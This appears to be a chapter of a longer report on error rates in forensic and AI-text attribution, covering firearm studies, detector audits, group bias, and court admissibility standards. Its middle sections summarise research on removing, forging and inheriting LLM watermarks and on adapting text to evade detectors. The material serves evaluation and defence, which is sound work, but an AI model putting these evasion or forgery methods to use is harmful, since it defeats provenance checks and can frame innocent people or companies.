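*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a large test by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers mailed sets of bullets to 173 volunteer examiners. Each set had one questioned bullet and two from a known gun. In about two thirds of the sets, the questioned bullet came from a different gun of the same make and model. The examiners could choose between identification, elimination and three grades of inconclusive. The table leaves out 73 comparisons without a usable answer, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the counts.

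| Answer | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio for the same gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 | 109 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | 127 | 268 | 0.96 |
| Inconclusive, neither agreement nor disagreement | 125 | 848 | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 36 | 745 | 0.10 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1,405 | 2,842 | |

The false positive rate for bullets can be any of three figures:

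- If inconclusive answers count as correct, or at least not as errors, it is 20 out of 2,842, or 0.7 percent.
- If the tester leaves them out, it is 20 out of 981, or 2 percent.
- If they count as wrong, it is 1,881 out of 2,842, or 66 percent.

Chumbley and colleagues use the first method. They argue that some bullets carry too few marks for a definite conclusion, and that examiners should say so. Many participants also complained that they didn't have the gun or know how many shots separated the bullets, and some laboratories forbid eliminations without that information. The objection to this method is that an examiner could avoid every error by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison was difficult. Hofmann, VanderPlas and Carriquiry found in a 2020 review (summarised by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics) that the most cited firearms studies treated inconclusive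 answers in significantly different ways. This makes the studies' published error rates hard to compare.

When an examiner declares an identification, a court needs to know how often examiners do so for bullets from different guns, which is 0.7 percent of the time. Leaving out inconclusive answers would lower the likelihood ratio from 109 to 47 without good reason, since the examiner in this case did reach a conclusion. The 66 percent figure is relevant to a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet, because it is the chance that the examination fails to clear them.

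With likelihood ratios, there is also no need to call an inconclusive answer right or wrong. An inconclusive answer of "some disagreement" was almost as strong evidence of different guns as an elimination, so a court that heard only "inconclusive" would miss evidence that favoured the defendant. "Some agreement" was no evidence either way, but a jury could easily think it pointed to the suspect's gun.

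The 0.7 percent applies to casework only if examiners are as cautious there as they were in the bullet test, where about half of all usable answers were inconclusive. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), examiners reported that only 20 percent of their casework calls were inconclusive. The difference could arise because most real comparisons involve the right gun, but examiners may also reach conclusions more readily outside a study. The surveyed examiners estimated their profession's false positive rate at 1 percent, though very few could name a study to support the figure.

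The comparisons were not independent either. Ten examiners made all 20 false identifications, and five of them made 15. Allowing for differences between examiners, Chumbley and colleagues estimate an average false identification rate of 0.66 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.4 percent. Treating every comparison as independent would give a narrower interval, from about 0.4 to 1.1 percent. Some statisticians reject all of this research. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that the studies' design flaws are so serious that examiners' error rates remain unknown. Undark (2026) reports that the dispute continues and that a journal is investigating a 2025 paper on the subject after complaints.

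### Detectors that answer "mixed" or "uncertain"

Several AI detectors can also give a middle answer, such as "mixed", and their false positive rate can depend on whether that answer counts as positive. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's programme. Among essays from 2020 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no AI text, Pangram labelled at most 0.1 percent "AI". If "mixed" also counts as positive, its false positive rate was between 1.4 and 2.8 percent, depending on the year.

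The effect can be much larger with human judges. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, people rated 30 human-written texts, calling 12 of them a mixture and 13 of the other 18 AI-written. The false positive rate was 72 percent if the mixtures are excluded, 43 percent if they count as correct and 83 percent if they count as wrong.

A method's false positive rate depends on how the tester counts "uncertain" answers. Suppose a method examines 1,000 essays that Claude didn't write and answers "Claude" for 10, "not Claude" for 90 and "uncertain" for 900. Its false positive rate is 1 percent of all the essays but 10 percent of those it reached a conclusion on. A report should give all three counts for each source, so that readers can calculate both rates and work out how much evidence an "uncertain" answer provides. If a university holds a hearing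 whenever a method answers "mixed", it should count "mixed" as a positive result when calculating the false positive rate for its students.

Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as an error for both human and AI texts, since none of its passages were mixtures. This did not affect the false positive rates, because neither Pangram nor GPTZero labeled any human passage "mixed". When AI models imitated particular authors, however, Pangram's miss rate was 10.1 percent if "mixed" counts as a miss and 6.1 percent if it counts as a detection.

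### Testing one text against many sources

If an investigator tests a text against 20 models, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

The same 18 percent applies to a watermark detector that tries 20 keys, or to a detector that splits a long essay into 20 passages and reports the most suspicious one. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for watermark keys. When attribution relies on style, errors are less independent because a text that resembles one model often resembles related models too. The chance of at least one false match is then usually lower, but several false matches may occur together.

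The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1 percent with 20 models, each test needs a rate of 0.05 percent, and confirming that rate takes about 6,000 clean texts per model. An investigator who had a reason to suspect one model beforehand and tested only that one needs no correction. Investigators should therefore report how many models, keys and passages they tried, including those that didn't match.

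University applicants each submit several essays, so a detector can wrongly flag a larger share of applicants than of essays. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero wrongly labelled 1.4 percent of the 2020 essays "AI" or "mixed" when they counted labels at any confidence level. It flagged at least one essay for 6.4 percent of that year's applicants. With five essays each and independent errors, the figure would be 6.8 percent, so the errors were close to independent. Under the strictest rule, which counted only "AI" labels with high confidence, an average of 0.8 percent of applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged.

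### Audits of commercial detectors

The audits in the table tested detectors on human writing, using either each detector's own labels or a threshold of 0.5. For Isley and colleagues, the table shows the range over three years, with high confidence required for GPTZero.

| Audit | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
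| Epoch AI | 495 passages by well-known authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from a benchmark | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays from 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |

These are good results, especially for Pangram. Its upper bound is 0.15 percent based on the 1,992 passages alone, and 0.03 percent for a later version based on the 9,687 human documents in the test by Desai and colleagues. Most of the texts in the table were public, so the companies may have trained their detectors on some of them. The results on the admissions essays are more convincing because those essays were private. However, all five audits measured detection, and none measured how often a method names the wrong model.

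Originality.ai's false positive rates in the two audits differ by a factor of more than 30. Sixteen of its 19 false positives in the Epoch AI audit were fiction, where it flagged 10 percent of the passages. Jabarian and Imas also tested a large fiction sample, but it came from English novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI's came from more recent short fiction. The detector may also have changed between the audits. A magazine editor who relied on the lower rate, 0.1 percent, could have accused many more innocent authors than expected.

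Audits of recent writing are harder to interpret because nobody knows which texts humans wrote. Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent, and Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1 percent in chemistry to 26.6 percent in theology. Actual AI use is a better explanation for most of this gap between fields than uneven detector errors. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which puts its false positive rate on them below 4 percent, so errors could account for the 26.6 percent only if human theologians had changed their style considerably. The researchers treat the gap as a sign of uneven errors, though they accept that the flagged abstracts are not confirmed false positives.

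### Differences between groups of writers

A low average error rate can hide a high one for a small group. In the best-known case, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors flagged most English essays by non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of essays by American eighth-graders, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share fell. ChatGPT had rewritten both sets, so its involvement alone can't explain the opposite results. The detectors of that time evidently flagged essays for their simple vocabulary.

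Later results depend heavily on the detector. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on about 4,000 school essays by English learners and 4,000 by other students. One detector, Desklib, wrongly flagged 23 percent of the learners' essays and 15 percent of the others. Another, E5-small, flagged 80 and 76 percent, so it was useless for both groups. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues' 2026 comparison of sixteen systems, in which learners' essays were again labeled as AI more often. The citing paper suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes, such as a strict essay format, rather than from the group itself.

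In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with the same manuscripts after a native-speaking editor had corrected them, to separate the effect of the language from that of the writer. One of the researchers works for the editing company. On texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. If non-native phrasing were the main cause of false positives, editing should have lowered these rates. It lowered one detector's rate from 17 to 8 percent, but raised another's from 25 to 32 percent and hardly changed those near 100 percent. For the detectors near 100 percent, a badly chosen default threshold is a more likely cause than the writers' English.

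The evidence on current commercial detectors is more reassuring but more limited. Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But GPTZero made so few errors on these essays that the study could have missed a moderate difference. An auditor needs about 2,300 essays from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1 and 2 percent. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero and two other tools on scholarly abstracts and did find that errors disproportionately affected non-native authors and certain disciplines. Neither result supports citing the 2023 figures as evidence against a 2026 detector.

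Evidence for other groups is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. A detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from autism forums and 1.5 percent of those from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum.

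### When an error rate expires

An error rate applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 in June 2026, while Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2, Isley and colleagues 3.1, and Desai and colleagues 4.1. Epoch AI warns that companies can update detectors without notice. A university that cites an audit of one version while using another assumes that the update did not increase the error rate.

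The texts being tested also change. For detection, the main risk from a new AI model is a higher miss rate, since the model doesn't alter what people wrote. For attribution, a new model can also raise the false positive rate, as happened when Kimi K3 was confused with Claude. Human writing can also change as people pick up habits from AI text, and testing on essays from before ChatGPT can't reveal the errors this may cause.

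Jabarian and Imas call for routine public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. For a university that attributes essays to models, retesting would involve several steps:

- After each detector update, rerun a private set of texts with known sources, without changing the threshold.
- When students start using a new model, have it write at least 300 essays on different prompts and count how many the method attributes to M. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.
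- Each year, add supervised essays by current students, with enough from second-language writers to measure their error rate separately.
- In every case, save the detector's version, the date and the raw score.

The last step matters because a hearing may take place months after the test. If the company has since withdrawn the version that flagged the essay, nobody can measure that version's error rate, and the university has to rely on an audit from the time of the test. Running the essay through the current version doesn't show how reliable the original result was, because the current version has its own error rate.

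## Removal, forgery and inherited traces

Most published error rates come from tests in which nobody tried to mislead the method. In a real dispute, somebody may have a reason to. A method can also go wrong without any attacker, because one model has learned from another. These threats cause different errors:

- Removal hides the true source. Someone rewrites a text by model M until the method no longer attributes it to M, which raises the false negative rate.
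- Forgery makes M look like the source of a text that M didn't produce, which raises the false positive rate.
- Inheritance also raises the false positive rate. A model trained on M's outputs picks up M's watermark or style, and the method attributes that model's texts to M.

### How each threat changes the evidence

Suppose a detector finds M's watermark in 90 percent of M's texts and 0.1 percent of other texts. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 900. If users rewrite half of M's texts until the mark is gone, the detector finds it in 45 percent of M's texts and the ratio falls to 450, which is still very strong evidence. Suppose instead that nobody removes the mark, but 1 percent of the texts from other sources are forgeries and the detector finds the mark in 95 percent of those. The false positive rate rises to about 1.05 percent and the ratio falls to 86. A few forgeries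 weaken an accusation much more than widespread removal does. Inherited marks have the same effect as forgeries.

Removal mainly weakens negative results. In the example, the mark is about ten times as likely to be missing from a text M didn't write as from one it did. Once users strip the mark from half of M's texts, that ratio falls to 1.8. A missing watermark is then only weak evidence that a student didn't use Claude, but removal doesn't create false evidence against her.

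Research on watermark attacks has concentrated on removal rather than forgery. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier work on attacking watermarks tried to erase them. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both threats, but its main comparison of removal attacks covers 26,096 outputs and its forgery check covers 800. One reason is probably that removal is easier to test. A researcher can rewrite marked text and run the detector again, whereas forgers usually have to learn how the watermark behaves first. Legislation also encourages this focus. A Californian law quoted by Tamim and Khan requires disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

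### A test of watermarks as court evidence

Tamim and Khan tested whether watermark evidence would survive if a defence lawyer had the text reworded. They studied the green-list watermark, a variant called Unigram whose green list never changes, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each watermark, they generated 30 marked texts, two from each of 15 prompts. They then used a small Qwen model to attempt 15 paraphrases of each text. They kept the 846 paraphrases that, according to automatic measures, stayed close to the original in meaning, changed enough of the wording and had a similar length.

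| | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any paraphrasing | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Valid paraphrases | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Paraphrases of detectable texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

SynthID-Text performed poorly even without an attack. All 24 missed texts scored in the detector's "uncertain" range, and moving the threshold by 10 percent changed 94 percent of the verdicts. One of the ten false positives was a standard typing-test sentence. The detection rate was 20 percent and the false positive rate was 5.4 percent, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 3.7.

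Tamim and Khan conclude that none of the three configurations is good enough for court. They also scored each watermark out of 60 on criteria such as repeatability, peer review and documentation. Unigram got 40 points, the minimum for "conditionally" ready, although it had the highest miss rate. They present this as a warning that a useless method can still get a passing score.

The paraphrasing results are less conclusive than they look. The 100 green-list paraphrases came from only 9 texts, because the detector had missed the other 21. Unigram's 41 came from 5 texts and SynthID-Text's 59 from 6. The watermark is likely to survive in either all paraphrases of a text or none. If that always holds, the green-list result is equivalent to losing the watermark in nine out of nine trials, which is compatible with a survival rate of up to 28 percent. For Unigram the limit is 45 percent. The researchers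 ran everything twice with the same random seed and got identical outputs, so the second run added no data.

The texts were also only 50 tokens long, which probably explains much of the initial miss rate. Both green-list detectors required a z-score of 4. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80 percent) to reach that score, while a 200-token text needs 129 (65 percent). Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected nearly all marked 200-token texts with one setting of the green list.

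Tamim and Khan's study used small models, with 1.5 billion parameters for the two green-list methods and 9 billion for SynthID-Text. Its SynthID-Text figures come from the open-source code with one detector and threshold, not from Google's own system. Results from that code can vary widely between tasks. When Li and colleagues used it on Llama and Qwen models, the detector found the watermark in 192 of 200 texts that continued passages from web pages, but in only 113 of 200 that answered general instructions. Tamim and Khan's study is good evidence that a watermark in a paragraph or two can be too weak to use, but its percentages don't apply to a 900-token essay by Claude.

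### Removal on a larger scale

In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a much larger comparison. Their platform, WaterPark, includes 10 watermarks and 12 removal attacks. They used models with up to 14 billion parameters and set every detector to a false positive rate of 1 percent. The table gives detection rates for the same three watermarks on the largest model, which wrote conclusions for academic papers.

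| What happened to the marked text | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Moderate paraphrasing | 49% | 88% | 50% |
| Translation into French and back | 22% | 92% | 23% |
| Dilution with human text until a tenth is marked | 0% | 86% | 4% |

Unigram's watermark survived in 88 percent of paraphrased texts here, while Tamim and Khan found that it survived in none. The difference shows how much a removal rate depends on the text length, the threshold and the models. Tamim and Khan note that in WaterPark's results, detection of the green list under one attack ranged from 86 percent on one model to 33 percent on another.

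Liang and colleagues also tested a better paraphraser, ChatGPT, on 100 detectable texts for each watermark. After one round of paraphrasing, every detection rate was below 30 percent. They say this attack may be outside the scope of their study, which assumes that the attacker's model is weaker than the watermarked one. They reason that someone with an equally good unmarked model could have used it to write the text directly. That is true of a careful attacker, but a student may well write an essay with one chatbot and then ask another to reword it.

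An attack also has to leave the text usable, so Li and colleagues had an automatic judge grade the results. The most selective attack on SynthID-Text removed the mark from 186 of 191 texts, but only 49 of the results were acceptable. Ordinary rewriting by a language model was the most effective approach, and it requires no knowledge of watermarks. It removed the mark from 178 of 192 texts, and 170 of those were acceptable.

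### Whether any watermark can resist removal

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that this weakness is unavoidable. It defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the content's quality, and proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

Their attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the marked text. A student who wants to hide Claude's help only needs some other essay that would get the same grade. She can start from Claude's essay and make many small random changes, undoing any that lower the quality. The proof assumes:

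- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good as the original.
- Small changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and do so quickly enough that the text soon no longer depends on where it started.

If both assumptions hold, the final text has no connection with the secret key, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark. The second assumption fails when a question has only one good answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either. In an experiment with the green-list watermark, the attack reduced the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the attacked texts only slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

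*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. In all 4,555 tests, language models could still identify which of two starting texts a result came from after 100 to 1,000 rounds of changes. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of 77 percent against human ratings, so errors would build up over hundreds of changes. The attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time on average. Human reviewers judged many of the successful results worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to about 10 percent.

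The removal rates are stronger evidence than the tracing test, because a story can keep a recognisable plot after losing every trace of the key. But they come from tests with three watermarks, ten volunteer reviewers and attackers whose tools were weaker than the marked model. WaterPark found that a single paraphrase by ChatGPT was much better at removing watermarks, although it relied on automatic measures of quality. Both sets of results can hold if removal is difficult with weak tools and easy with a good chatbot.

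Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful for catching people who copy and paste, and for making cheating or misinformation harder. Their theorem concerns only removal, so it gives no reason to doubt that a mark the detector did find came from the named model.

### Forged watermarks

The simplest way to forge an attribution is to alter text that the model did produce. *DualGuard* (2025) describes attackers who insert harmful content into watermarked text. The watermark often survives, so the detector still attributes the altered text to the model. A watermark that resists removal makes this easier. In WaterPark, the SynthID-Text detector still recognised 92 percent of watermarked texts after an attack that replaced words with synonyms. That result is good for catching a student who swaps a few words, but it also suggests that someone could turn a harmless letter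 by Claude into a threat by changing a few words, and the watermark would usually remain.

Other forgers learn enough about a watermark to put it into new text. Li and colleagues tried two such methods on four versions of the green list. In the first, the forger could query the watermarked model and see its token probabilities. The detector accepted 98 to 100 percent of the resulting texts, and 47 to 64 percent were both accepted and of adequate quality. The detector accepted at most 1 percent of texts from the second method, which used only collected samples. An and colleagues found that a version of the first method without the token probabilities still succeeded 82 to 96 percent of the time, so hiding them may not be enough to prevent forgery.

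An and colleagues' own method learns the watermark from 10,000 of the marked model's outputs, without access to the probabilities or knowing the type of watermark. They also measured the effect of training a model on those outputs without trying to forge the watermark. The table gives detection rates when a smaller Llama model was trained on marked text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Source of the text | Green list, book reports | SynthID-Text, creative writing | SynthID-Text, book reports |
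|---|---|---|---|
| The marked model | 75% | 98% | Not reported |
| A forger | 70% | 84% | 13% |
| A model trained on the marked outputs | 34% | 43% | 11% |
| The same smaller model before training | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the first two columns, the detector accepted forgeries nearly as often as genuine texts, but on book reports the attack on SynthID-Text hardly worked. With 4,000 outputs instead of 10,000, the forgery success rate in the first column fell from 70 to 49 percent. These experiments used open-source watermarks, small models and a stronger green-list setting than usual, which should make the list easier to learn. They didn't measure a forgery rate for the watermarks that Claude or Gemini uses.

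The last row shows a separate calibration problem. The researchers set the detectors to flag 1 percent of unmarked text, but across all the tests they flagged 6 to 15 percent of texts from models that had not been trained on watermarked text. Someone who trusted the 1 percent setting would calculate a likelihood ratio of 75 for a positive result on a book report. The ratio is only about 8 when calculated from the rate at which the detector flagged the unmarked model in the table.

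### Inherited marks and styles

If the alternative source is a model trained on the marked outputs, the ratio in the first column drops to 75/34, or 2.2. The accused student may have used such a model without knowing where its training data came from. Inheritance is a more realistic danger for her than forgery, which requires someone who wants to frame her. Models can inherit style in the same way, as Ko and colleagues showed for distilled models.

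The strength of an inherited watermark varies widely. In another of An and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from a 3-billion-parameter one that used the green list. The detector flagged 93 percent of the smaller model's book reports but only 44 percent of its creative writing. An investigator therefore can't apply a general correction for inheritance. If the student names the model she used, the investigator can have it write a few hundred essays on similar subjects and run the detector on them. This check doesn't work for a one-off forgery, because the forger won't supply more samples.

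When one company accuses another of distillation, an inherited watermark is evidence for the accusation. It shows a connection between the two models' training data, but not how the accused company obtained the data, since marked text also circulates on the web. A missing mark doesn't clear the accused company. An and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which paraphrasing the training data, or counteracting the mark as the model generates text, largely erased the inherited signal.

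### Imitating a person

A forger can also ask a chatbot to imitate someone else's style. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this on human targets. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, chat messages or tweets and had it rewrite another writer's text in that person's style. They then ran six verification methods on the results, including LambdaG, which Nini helped to develop.

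The methods largely withstood the imitations. Most of the calibrated likelihood ratios favoured a different author, though one neural method, AdHominem, often gave ratios close to 1. Elaborate prompts, including one that had the model draft several versions and vote on the best, worked no better overall than a one-sentence instruction.

Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, the LUAR method's rejection rate was 69 percent higher, in relative terms, for imitations than for other people's texts. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, LUAR rejected at most 59 percent of the emails by other people, so it was a weak method for this material. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and were less repetitive than the targets' own writing. They suspect that some methods were partly detecting AI text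 rather than comparing authors.

If so, the result is only weak evidence that these methods would catch one model imitating another. A method may reject an email forged in a colleague's style because it reads like a chatbot's writing, but that clue doesn't help when a user asks Kimi K3 to write like Claude, because both are chatbots. The study also covers only unskilled forgers, who used a model from 2024 and couldn't fine-tune it or test their texts on a verification method first. GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every target in each of the three genres, so the results may partly reflect those three texts.

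### Describing the adversary

Reported robustness to paraphrasing ranges from the 88 percent that Unigram kept in WaterPark to the zero that Tamim and Khan found. A claim that a method is "robust to paraphrasing" should therefore describe four things about the attacker it assumes.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the method and its key | An and colleagues' forger didn't know the type of watermark, so keeping it secret is not a sufficient defence |
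| Access: how many outputs the attacker can collect, and whether they include token probabilities | Forgery succeeded 70 percent of the time with 10,000 outputs and 49 percent with 4,000 |
| Effort: the attacker's tools, time and required quality | Moderate paraphrasing left half of the SynthID-Text marks detectable, but one round with ChatGPT left fewer than 30 percent |
| Adaptation: whether the attacker can test texts on the detector and try again | Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time without feedback and 36 percent if the attacker could keep the version with the lowest score |

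Attackers can adapt text to evade a detector even when the detector is private. Liang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a substitute detector on watermarked and unwatermarked samples, then altered texts until the substitute no longer flagged them. For most watermarks, the real detectors then found the mark in fewer than 10 percent of texts, though the attack changed the wording more than paraphrasing did. With a commercial style detector, a student doesn't need a substitute, because she can paste in her essay, see the score and revise. A miss rate measured on texts that weren't revised this way will understate how often the detector misses essays by students who do this.

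Restricting access to a detector, as Anthropic does, makes it harder for attackers to adapt to it but also prevents the accused from checking the result. A provider could reduce this conflict by letting an independent laboratory run a limited number of tests for both sides.

Which threats are worth testing depends on who might benefit. A student has no reason to forge Claude's watermark in her own essay, so her university should focus on inherited marks and on essays that mix her own words with Claude's. If a false news story carries OpenAI's watermark, forgery is a serious possibility, because the author may want readers to blame OpenAI. The university could describe its test like this: "We tested essays that students had edited by hand or reworded once with a free chatbot. We did not test students who could consult the detector, or models trained on Claude's outputs." The disciplinary panel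 would then know that a positive result doesn't rule out such a model, and could ask the student which model she used.

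## What courts have required

Before a jury can weigh an expert's claim that Claude wrote a text, a judge has to decide whether the claim is admissible as evidence. American courts have explicit tests for admissibility, yet for decades they admitted several kinds of comparison evidence that nobody had properly validated.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted an expert to testify that a blood-pressure test showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use this standard. The result depends on who counts as the field, so bite-mark matching would pass if only the forensic dentists who practice it counted.

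The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge has to examine whether the expert's method is scientifically valid. The court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
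- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

Judges weigh these considerations and can admit testimony based on a method that fails one of them. In 1999, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs expert testimony. Since December 2023, the party offering a qualified expert has had to show that four things are more likely than not:

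- (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury).
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The four requirements predate the 2023 amendment. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating them as questions of weight, which left the jury to decide whether a method worked. For forensic comparison, the committee's official note to the amendment advises judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible, and experts to avoid claiming complete certainty if their method is subjective.

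When a judge decides whether to admit expert testimony that Claude wrote a text, the "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the expert's work, so a judge who admits the testimony has not found that Claude probably wrote the text.

### The approach in England and Wales

In English criminal courts, which have no equivalent of *Daubert*, a judge considers whether the evidence would help the jury, whether the witness is an expert, and whether the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a stricter statutory reliability test. The government chose not to legislate, but in 2014 practice directions for the criminal courts adopted much of the proposal. They list factors such as the quality of the data, the validity of the method and the margin of uncertainty.

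The American and English lists are therefore similar. English judges have more freedom in applying theirs, and older decisions show how far that freedom can extend.

### Voice comparison

American courts disagreed about voiceprints from the start. A California appeals court rejected Kersta's testimony in *People v. King* (1968). After Tosi's large study, some courts began to admit spectrograms, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded them in *United States v. Addison* (1974), as did California's Supreme Court in *People v. Kelly* (1976). In *Kelly*, the prosecution's only witness on general acceptance was a Michigan police officer and leading advocate of the technique, and the court wanted to hear from scientists without such a stake in it.

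Another federal appeals court admitted voiceprints in *United States v. Williams* (1978), after considering error rates and professional standards rather than how many experts supported the technique. The National Research Council criticized such error rates only a year later. *Daubert* later cited *Williams* for the importance of standards.

In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal court in Texas applied *Daubert* to the same technique. Robert Angleton was accused of arranging his wife's murder, and the defence wanted an expert to testify from spectrograms that a voice on a recording was not his. The court excluded the testimony because the technique did not meet the standard.

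Courts have given less consideration to newer, statistical methods. In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a federal court in New York heard days of argument about automatic speaker comparison, but the defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled.

The English Court of Appeal was more permissive in *R v Robb* (1991). It held that the jury could hear evidence from a phonetician who had identified a kidnapper's voice by ear alone, although most specialists thought that listening should be backed up by acoustic measurements. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v O'Doherty* (2002) and required acoustic analysis as well, with some exceptions. In *R v Flynn* (2008), the English court thought it "neither possible nor desirable" to go that far, though it quashed convictions that depended on police officers recognising voices in a poor recording.

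English courts allow testimony from an expert who only listens to the recordings. Yet in *R v Slade* (2015) the Court of Appeal declined to receive new evidence from speaker-recognition software, even though error rates are easiest to measure for this kind of method.

### Firearms and *Abruquah v. State*

Maryland's highest court adopted the *Frye* test in a 1978 voiceprint case and replaced it with the *Daubert* factors in 2020. *Abruquah v. State* (2023) was its first major decision on firearms comparison under the new standard. In that case, an examiner had told the jury in a murder trial, without qualification, that bullets from the scene came from the defendant's revolver.

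The court held, by four votes to three, that the judge should not have allowed this. The studies supported testimony that the marks were consistent with that revolver, but they did not show that examiners could reliably name one gun as the source. Much of the argument was about the "inconclusive" answers in tests such as the FBI and Ames Laboratory's. The majority reasoned that if even some of those answers were errors, the low published error rates could not be trusted. The court ordered a new trial.

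The majority was right to limit the conclusion to what the tests supported. But a jury can't tell from "consistent with" how strong the evidence is. An essay in Claude's style is consistent with Claude, and nearly as consistent with Kimi K3. An examiner who reports only that it is consistent with Claude doesn't overstate the evidence, but also doesn't disclose that it may be extremely weak.

### Why judges admitted criticised methods

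Courts have admitted bite-mark evidence largely because of precedent. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California court admitted it while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people by bite marks. The marks were unusually deep and clear, and the court thought jurors could see the resemblance for themselves. Later courts cited *Marx* to support admitting much poorer marks. The same could happen with model attribution if a court admits a method that is very good at telling Claude from ChatGPT, and other courts then cite the ruling in cases about open-weight models.

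Some judges also mistook long use for testing. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), a federal judge in Indiana reasoned that adversarial proceedings had tested fingerprint comparison for about a century. But a guilty verdict can't confirm a fingerprint match, since juries often rely on the match to convict.

Judges who had doubts could leave them to cross-examination. That works if the other side can afford an expert who knows the method's weaknesses, but many criminal defendants can't. Appeals courts had little reason to step in, because they overturn a trial judge's decision on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. Even after the critical reviews of 2009 and 2016, many judges preferred to restrict an examiner's wording rather than exclude the testimony.

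### Rulings on AI detectors

The best-known ruling on a detector's output came from a New York court that applied none of these tests. Orion Newby sued Adelphi University through an Article 78 petition. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) explains that the court in such a case reviews whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, and does not decide afresh whether the student cheated.

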